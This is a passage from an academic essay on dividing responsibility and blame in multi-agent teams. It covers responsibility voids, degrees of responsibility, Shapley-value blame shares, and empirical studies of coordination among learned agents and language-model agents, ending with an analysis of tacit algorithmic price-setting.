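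This reply is fairly convincing for colleagues at an airport, but much less so for safety inspectors who have sworn to report what they find, because an inspector who lies about the brakes to get the right overall verdict does something wrong. Braham and van Hees accept that a void arises if morality forbids strategic voting, and call it a normative void.

Braham and van Hees describe another kind of void, the epistemic void, which comes from false but justified beliefs. Suppose each of the three robots has good reason to be certain that the other two are switched off. Each then expects the crate to stay put whatever it does, so no alternative to pushing seems less likely to contribute to moving it. All three push, the crate moves and someone gets hurt, but none of them is responsible. In their 2011 paper on voids, Braham and van Hees argued that such cases are too peculiar to matter much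 in committees. They later conceded that their arguments about both kinds of void are not very convincing outside committees.

In their example from outside committees, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option that would have made it less likely. Two robots that can't communicate would be in the same position if both sides of the crate were equally good and they happened to push different ones.

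But the friends' void depends on when the analysis starts. If it starts when they made the appointment, either friend could have made the failure less likely by asking "where?" An investigator who finds a void should check what the members could have done earlier, as in the case of the robots that switched off their radio.

Braham and van Hees also prove that voids are difficult to eliminate by design. Their theorem concerns what they call fragmentation, where the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. In their example, a hiring committee is split equally among Ben and Alice, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair's vote breaks the tie in Ben's favor. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but not for it hiring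 a man. A member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a theorist.

According to the theorem, a procedure that never produces voids or fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome. Any other procedure will produce one or the other for some combination of choices and beliefs, though not necessarily often. The proof treats features of an outcome as relevant even if nobody would care about them. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, because a void removes the members' reason to prevent the same harm from happening again.

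### Degrees of responsibility

The three conditions determine whether someone is responsible, but not how much. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this by how close an agent came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the agent's action. If the action was a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

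1 / (k + 1)

and otherwise it is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every supporter is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. For each of the three pushers, one of the others would have to stop, which gives a degree of 1/2.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), these degrees match, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. But counting changes can ignore differences in power. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter is allowed to split their votes, a 500–500 split would make the second voter's vote decisive. The split counts as one change, so the second voter's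 degree of responsibility is 1/2, however many votes the first controls.

The degree of responsibility is defined for cases where all the facts are known, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given its beliefs. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

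### Dividing a group's blame

Degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total. The degrees of the six supporters in the 6–5 election add up to 6, so they would not help a court divide a fine. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) therefore start with the blame of the whole group and then divide it among its members.

In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of individual blame depends on how much an agent thought it could change the probability of the outcome, so it gives each fisherman a score near 0, although the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

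For a group, Friedenberg and Halpern ask what its members could have achieved by coordinating, and how costly that would have been. Let δ be the amount by which coordination would have lowered the probability of the outcome, c its extra cost, and N a number that sets how much costs matter. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value, over all the ways it could have coordinated, of

δ × (N − c) / N

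Suppose the fishermen could have agreed on a system of fines that lowered the probability of losing the fish from 1 to 0.2, at a cost of a quarter of N. If this was their best option, their blameworthiness is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If they had no common language and coordination was nearly impossible, their blameworthiness would be close to 0.

To divide this among the members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a standard method from cooperative game theory. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, in random order. A member's share is the average amount by which their arrival raises the group's blameworthiness. In symbols, if b(S) is the blameworthiness of a group S and there are n agents in total, agent j's share is

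Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [b(S) − b(S without j)]

where the sum runs over every group S that includes j. This is the only method that meets three requirements:

- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the agents changes nothing.
- If an agent adds at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another, its share is at least as large.

If the three pushers can coordinate at no cost, one robot could not have kept the crate still, but any two could have. The first robot to join therefore adds 0, the second adds 1 and the third adds 0. Each robot is equally likely to be second, so each has a share of 1/3.

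The table compares the two measures for each agent who contributed to the outcome, again assuming that coordination has no cost. The fishermen's figures and the voters' shares are calculated here from the definitions.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 1 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Three pushers when two are enough | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 100 fishermen, all overfishing | 1/91 | 1/100 |

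Friedenberg and Halpern's main worked example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote against it and the bill fails. The first member thought that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting for it and that members could raise everyone's chances by applying social pressure. Other members each differ from her in one respect.

| Difference from the first member | Group's blame | Member's own blame |
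|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Could change her own vote at a quarter of the cost | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Thought pressure would be less effective | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Thought the others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member who voted yes is still partly to blame, because she could have pressured the others. The member who doubted that pressure would work is slightly more to blame, although she thought the group could do less. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that one member's vote can matter more when the group has few good options.

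Each row uses that member's own beliefs, so the individual scores don't add up to a single figure for the group. A court could instead use the beliefs a reasonable person would have had, which Friedenberg and Halpern allow. That would also prevent members from reducing their blame by holding convenient beliefs.

### Blame over many steps

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action, but a team in a Markov game or a Dec-POMDP acts repeatedly. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares ways of assigning blame in such settings and finds that no single method is best, because desirable properties conflict. The three pushers can illustrate such a conflict. Another standard method, the Banzhaf index, averages what a robot adds to each possible group of the others, counting each group equally. It gives each pusher 1/2, for a total of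 1.5, which is more blame than the group has.

An agent that acts repeatedly can also manipulate its degree of responsibility by behaving worse. Suppose a robot can ruin a delivery either by dropping it or by leaving it in the rain. If it only drops the delivery, its degree of responsibility is 1. If it does both, undoing one mistake would no longer save the delivery, so each mistake has a degree of only 1/2.

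In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou and Singla (2022) connect Dec-POMDPs to causal models so that an investigator can ask which actions actually caused an outcome. They argue that a measure of responsibility should account for how many of the actual causes an agent took part in, and for the agent's ability to manipulate its own degree of responsibility. In simulations, different definitions of causation led to different assignments of responsibility. Finding all the causes can take a lot of computation, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) searches for them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising branches of a decision tree first.

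### What a shared intention adds

If the crate crushes someone, each robot pushing it has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's definition, whether the robots had agreed to crush the person or merely had matching factory settings. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of the definition, but say that moral questions require considering them.

An agreement can matter indirectly in Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, because agents who have one can usually coordinate more easily. If calling off the push would have cost the robots 5% of N, each has a share of about 0.32. If it would have cost 90% of N, because they couldn't communicate, each has a share of about 0.03. But robots with a working radio and no agreement would also score 0.32, because the measure depends on their ability to coordinate and not on whether they intended anything together.

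One argument for holding each member answerable for the whole outcome starts from Bratman's account, in which each participant intends that *they* act together. When three people plan a killing together, each intends the whole death, though each person's causal share may be only a third. Several people can be fully answerable for one outcome, just as each of the six voters on the winning side of a 6–5 election can have a degree of responsibility of 1.

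The law sometimes treats people similarly. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover all the damages from any one defendant, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that this means each defendant deserves all the blame. They think it more reasonable to suppose that courts also consider things other than blame when they impose penalties. This seems right, since the rule also protects the injured person when one defendant can't pay, and blame may still matter when the defendants settle up among themselves.

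On Gilbert's account, however, joint commitment makes the members answerable to each other, which doesn't automatically make each of them answerable to the person they hurt. If she is right that people can have a collective goal that none of them has personally, a group could be committed to a harm that no member intends. That would be a responsibility void as Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe it, even though the group has a shared intention in Gilbert's sense.

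Individualists object to holding anyone responsible for more than their own conduct. Braham and van Hees cite an old worry that collective responsibility would implicate everyone in everyone else's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the resulting dispute. Blaming a group for harm that only some members caused seems unjust to the rest, but refusing to blame groups may make it harder to prevent serious harms that many people really do cause together.

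Others think that blaming individuals can leave some of the responsibility unaccounted for. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible case where individuals are responsible, but their combined responsibility seems too little for the harm. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who compares a group to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has a definite share in it. If he is right, some blame belongs to a group and can't be divided, and it is a mistake to require that individual shares add up to the group's total.

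A reasonable middle position is that a shared intention makes each member answerable for the outcome they intended together, but not for everything that happens in pursuing it. If two people agree to steal a crate and one unexpectedly attacks a guard, both are answerable for the whole theft, but only the attacker is answerable for the injury, unless the other should have foreseen it. This position keeps Braham and van Hees's idea that people can be responsible for different features of an outcome. However, it gives weight to the agreement itself, while their framework bases responsibility only on how each person's conduct contributed.

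### Members who joined unknowingly or withdrew

Suppose Robot 3 has good reason to believe that the crate is bolted to the floor and that its push is only a strength test. Its degree of responsibility is still 1/2, like that of the other two, because its push was equally a cause. Its degree of blame is 0 if it was certain about the bolts. If it saw a 10% chance that the crate was loose and knew that the others were pushing, its degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. Chockler and Halpern give the similar example of a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects, and note that what the doctor *should* have known may matter more than what the doctor knew.

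The Shapley share depends on whose beliefs the investigator uses. Given Robot 3's beliefs, the crate had no chance of moving, so there is no blame to divide. Given the beliefs of someone who knew the crate was loose, Robot 3's share is 1/3, the same as the others'. The second answer seems unfair to a robot that had been deceived, and Robot 3's lack of a shared intention is a reason to reject it. Robot 3 never intended that they move the crate and never expressed readiness to commit itself to moving it, so it shares no such intention on either Bratman's account or Gilbert's. On theories that base collective responsibility on mere membership of a group, Robot 3 would still be responsible.

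When one agent withdraws, the scores of those who stay change. If Robot 3 drives off before the push and the other two move the crate without it, their degrees of responsibility rise from 1/2 to 1 each, and their Shapley shares rise from 1/3 to 1/2 each. Robot 3's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0, and its Shapley share also falls to 0 if it could not have stopped them.

Now suppose that any robot could have called off the job by radio, with no downside, and the others would have obeyed. Each robot could then have kept the crate from moving by itself, so each has a share of 1/3, including Robot 3, even if it drove off without telling the others. If Robot 3 had called and the others had pushed anyway, its share would be 0. The duty to inform teammates in a joint persistent goal might also lead Robot 3 to call, but telling the others that it has quit is different from trying to stop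 them or warning the person in the crate's path.

Leaving also doesn't undo what a member has already contributed. Suppose Robot 3 drew up the plan before it left, and the others would not have pushed without one. Then drawing up the plan is a cause of the injury, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Robot 3 no longer has the intention, but it did when it drew up the plan, so its withdrawal is at best a reason for leniency.

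## Evidence from learned teams and language-model agents

Real teams of artificial agents mostly learn to cooperate by trial and error or follow instructions written for a language model. They leave no agreement to inspect, whereas the writer of an invented example can stipulate which robots made one. Researchers who study these teams often write about "intentions" and "theory of mind", but they usually measure how well a team performs, not whether its members share an intention.

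### Intention sharing by message

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, "intention sharing" usually means that an agent sends its teammates a prediction of its own next steps. Kim, Park and Sung (2021) named the method in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learns a model of its surroundings and of the other agents. It predicts what the others will do and what it would see next, and repeats this for several steps (*Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). It then compresses these predictions into a message that emphasises the most important parts. In Kim, Park and Sung's experiments, teams using the method did better than teams using other communication schemes. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) uses a similar message as a stand-in for an agent's short-term plan, so that a teammate doesn't have to infer the plan from the agent's movements.

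*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) applies the idea to self-driving cars in a traffic simulator. At each time step, the cars exchange two rounds of messages. In the first, each car sends a summary of what it sees and the probabilities it gave to its possible actions a moment ago. In the second, it sends a forecast. To make the forecast, the car predicts what it will see next and feeds this prediction into its own policy, which might give an 80% chance of slowing down and a 20% chance of changing lanes. It then does the same for the following step, taking the other cars' probabilities into account. The forecasts stop at two steps because success fell with longer ones.

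The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which every self-driving car reached its destination. The three systems in the middle rows share information about what the cars see, but not forecasts.

| System | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 | 70.7 | 10.5 |
| CommNet | 64.1 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
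| IntNet | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

The gain over MAGIC, the best of the other systems, was largest in lane merging, which demands the most cooperation. At an intersection with ten cars, 5.2% of IntNet's episodes included a collision, compared with 15.4% of IC3Net's. The cars also learned when to communicate, a learned counterpart of STEAM's rule for deciding when a message is worth sending. On average, each exchanged messages with fewer than half of the others without any loss of success. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing forecasts because the systems differ in other ways too, but the gap in lane merging is large enough that the forecasts probably help.

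These forecasts don't amount to a shared intention, though. Each describes what one car will probably do, not what the cars are doing together, and it doesn't commit the car to doing it. The cars' common reward doesn't supply what is missing, because the designers set it. Drivers in ordinary traffic exchange much the same information with indicators and brake lights without being a team.

Agents that share intentions without committing to them can also fail to coordinate. Suppose Robot 1 announces that it will push side A of the crate and Robot 2 announces side B. If each then changes its plan to match the other's announcement, they swap sides and are still on different sides. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this mismatch between messages and later actions "message deceiving", although the agents may not intend to deceive. In its solution, only one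 agent in each pair, the follower, sees the other's intention. The leader carries out the plan it announced, and the follower adapts.

This makes the announcement reliable, but only because the leader receives no information that would change its plan. The dependence also runs one way, whereas in Bratman's account it runs both ways. And a forecast of an action leaves out the reasons for it. A robot about to abandon a crate because it is bolted down could correctly forecast its departure without mentioning the bolts, which a joint persistent goal would commit it to reporting.

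### Modelling unfamiliar partners and opponents

Agents that train together often develop private conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and either guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or declines to guess and scores zero. Each pair that trains together settles on its own code. There are 24 ways to match four numbers with four actions, so a Bob from one pair will often misread an Alice from another until he has worked out her code.

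Ni and colleagues built an agent that does something similar in a two-player cooking game. They train ten partners with differing preferences, group them by how well they play with each other's teammates, and train one specialist for each group. During a game, neural networks predict the new partner's next subgoal, such as picking up an onion, and the agent uses the specialist for the group that seems to match best.

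The agent played with ten new partners in seven kitchens. It equalled or beat a single all-purpose agent in six kitchens when it could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when it could see only part. Replacing the 44 kinds of subgoal with six basic actions, such as moving left, changed the average score only slightly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising a partner's style of play, which doesn't require knowing the partner's goals.

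The new partners had fixed policies, so only one player was adapting to the other. Both were trying to get soup served, and parallel intentions plus good predictions by one player are enough to explain the results. Only tests that change the partner's situation could show more than that.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, question whether any single kind of prediction captures an intention. In rock-paper-scissors, the useful thing to predict is the opponent's next move, while a chess player also needs to anticipate positions many moves ahead. Their agent therefore learns to predict four things:

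- the other agents' next actions
- what the others can currently see
- the future state of the game
- its own future rewards

It combines the predictions in whatever proportions help it score. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested this in a simplified poker game, a predator-prey game, a food-collecting game and a football game with six opponents. The combined model generally matched or beat three earlier methods. No single prediction had the most influence in all four games, but the prediction of the agent's own future rewards did in two of them.

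In this work, the others' "intention" is therefore any information about them that improves the agent's own results. This definition is sensible for engineering, but it doesn't distinguish partners from opponents. In the food game, two agents have to cooperate to collect the larger items, and the method models the other collector the same way it models a poker opponent. Such a model could help an agent cooperate, but modeling another agent's intention well is not the same as sharing it. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues leave to future work the study of teams whose members share their models of the opposing side.

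### Acting on what a teammate knows

Language models can answer questions about what someone else knows, but a teammate also has to act on the answer. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities on the same tasks. Two or more agents in a simulated house have to achieve a goal together, such as putting an object on the right table. Each agent has private information, has access to only some rooms, and can send only a few messages. At the end, each agent also answers a question about what another agent knows. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so failures should mostly reflect how the agents handled private information.

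They tested seven language models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini-Pro, on a standard and a hard set of tasks. The table gives unweighted averages across the models.

| Tasks | Task completed | Question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Hard | 5.2% | 45.0% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where the models often knew what their teammates knew and still failed. But on the standard tasks there was no such gap on average, and Gemini-Pro completed more tasks (39.2%) than it answered questions correctly (27.5%). The way the tasks were made may explain part of the difference between the two sets. A program wrote new tasks using existing ones as examples. Earlier models had failed to complete 90% of the examples for the hard set and 80% of those for the standard set. This method favours tasks that are hard to complete, without selecting for harder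 questions.

In the headline result, all seven models scored 0% on the hard tasks when success meant completing a task in all three runs. This adds little to the average success rates, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, independently on each run, would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000. The published percentages are also consistent with about 40 tasks in each set, rather than the 150 that Juneja and colleagues state. For three of the models, missing runs count as failures.

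The review of individual failures is more informative. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. In seven cases, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after a teammate had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent finished a job without making sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. A joint persistent goal would have committed the team to preventing such failures.

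A common goal and a way to communicate are therefore not enough to make language models behave like a committed team. But an agent that stays silent may still have a shared intention, because it may want to help and misjudge what its teammate needs, or run out of messages. Successful communication wouldn't prove a shared intention either, since agents with parallel intentions can also have reasons to inform each other.

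### Coordination through a common workspace

Some agents coordinate without modelling each other. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026), small language models schedule a week of meetings without exchanging messages. A program divides the schedule into 20 two-hour blocks and gives each a penalty for empty slots, double bookings and uneven use of the rooms. A model sees one block and its penalty, and proposes a change. The program tests the proposals on copies of the schedule and keeps the ones that reduce the penalty most. It then leaves the changed blocks alone for a while so that the models work on others. Termites build nests similarly, by adding material where earlier deposits attract them.

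Each method had 270 attempts to place every meeting without double-booking anyone. The common workspace succeeded in 48.5% of attempts, compared with 11.1% for agents that discussed the schedule and 1.5% for a single agent that always worked on the worst block. Only the workspace solved any medium or hard problems.

Rodriguez contrasts this with Cohen and Levesque's theory and suggests that the schedule takes the place of mutual belief. It does serve part of the same function, since the models don't have to tell each other which blocks still need attention. But a schedule doesn't record who is committed to finishing it. Each model sees only its own block, so there is no reason to think it has beliefs about the other models, let alone about their beliefs.

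The experiment is also weaker evidence about coordination than the percentages suggest. A single agent that kept returning to its own work did about as well as two or four agents. The block penalties don't depend on each other, so there was little to coordinate. The workspace tested several changes at once, while the agent that worked on the worst block tested one at a time. Rodriguez expects larger models to preserve the ranking but didn't test any.

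If several agents fill in a schedule this way, they may not even have parallel intentions to complete it, because each deals with one block at a time. Their actions could still have a collective goal in Butterfill and Sinigaglia's sense, since the program coordinates them in a way that makes a finished schedule likely. The intention to produce the schedule is the programmer's, just as the intention to have the house painted was Abel's.

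### Signs of coordination in a whole group

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks in a group's record for coordination that its members' separate records can't explain. Ten language models each choose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see each other's numbers, and they don't know how many others are playing.

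The agents have to behave differently from each other to succeed. If all ten always chose the same number, the total would be a multiple of ten, so they could never hit a target of 105. If they all react to "too high" by subtracting 3, the total drops by 30 and may fall below the target. The group does better if some agents make large adjustments and others keep their numbers the same.

One of Riedl's measures uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let V_t be the group's error in round t and X_k,t the choice of agent k. The measure is

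S = I(V_t ; V_(t+1)) − Σ I(X_k,t ; V_(t+1))

The first term measures how well the group's present error predicts its next error. The sum adds up how well each agent's choice alone predicts that next error. A positive S means the group as a whole contains information about its future that its members, taken separately, do not.

For instance, suppose two agents each choose high or low at random, and the group's error depends only on whether their choices match. If the error stays the same from one round to the next, the two choices together give 1 bit of information, which predicts the next error perfectly. Neither choice gives any information about it alone, so S is 1.

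A low score doesn't rule out cooperation, as the crate example shows. Let V be the side that the robots push. If they agreed to push A every day, nothing varies, so every term is 0 and so is S. The robots with matching factory settings also score 0. Now suppose a pair uses each side equally often but rarely switches, and always switches together. The pair's side predicts the next day's side almost perfectly, but so does each robot's side alone, so S is close to 1 − 2, or −1, even though the robots are coordinating very well. Riedl acknowledges that overlap between agents reduces the score, and adds other measures that compare pairs and groups of three. Riedl also shuffles the data to check whether the results depend on which agent made which choice and on how the agents' choices line up in time.

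The groups played under three sets of instructions. When agents received only the rules, the records showed strong structure over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent an invented personality made them differ in stable ways. When the instructions also told agents to think about what the others might do, their differences became complementary and served the group's target. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), neither overlapping nor complementary information predicted success by itself, but the two together did.

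This is good evidence that a group of language models can be more organised than a collection of independent guessers, and that a line in the instructions can change how it is organised. It is much weaker evidence of a shared intention. The agents couldn't express readiness, agree on anything or inform each other, and the instruction to consider the others came from the experimenter. They also all received the same feedback, which can align agents as a coin toss aligned the two robots. Riedl found that baselines without coordination didn't explain the results, but agents can adapt to what they expect of unseen others while having only parallel intentions. Riedl doesn't attribute human-like thinking to the agents.

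A score for a whole group also doesn't show which agents are taking part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on a July 2026 incident in which only some of a large group of agents joined a collaboration. An investigator who scored such a group as a unit would mix participants with bystanders, and might attribute an intention to agents that never had it.

### High prices without an agreement

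Pricing software can make parallel behaviour look like a conspiracy. In an invented example, two shops each charge either £10 or £6 for the same product. Each earns £50 a week if both charge £10, and £30 if both charge £6. If only one charges £6, it earns £70 and the other earns £10. Each shop's program starts at £10 and then copies the rival's price from the week before.

Both shops will keep charging £10 without exchanging a message. If one owner overrode the program, cut the price to £6 for a week and then went back to £10, the shop would earn £70 in the first week and £10 in the second, when the rival copied the cut. Its total over the two weeks would be £80 instead of £100. Programs could learn rules like this from their profits without any designer intending high prices.

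The programs show several of the usual signs of a shared intention. Each keeps its price up only as long as the other does, much like the persistence that Bratman requires. If one shop cuts its price, its rival responds with something like a rebuke and then returns to £10. An investigator who changed one price to test the programs would therefore find strong interdependence.

If one shop's warehouse floods and it has nothing to sell, however, the rival's program does nothing to help it reopen. Each program follows a rule about the other's price and does not aim for both shops to do well. But the owners might have met beforehand and agreed to install these programs. The programs would still set the same prices, react the same way to a price cut and offer no help after the flood, so evidence of an agreement would have to come from how the owners chose their software.
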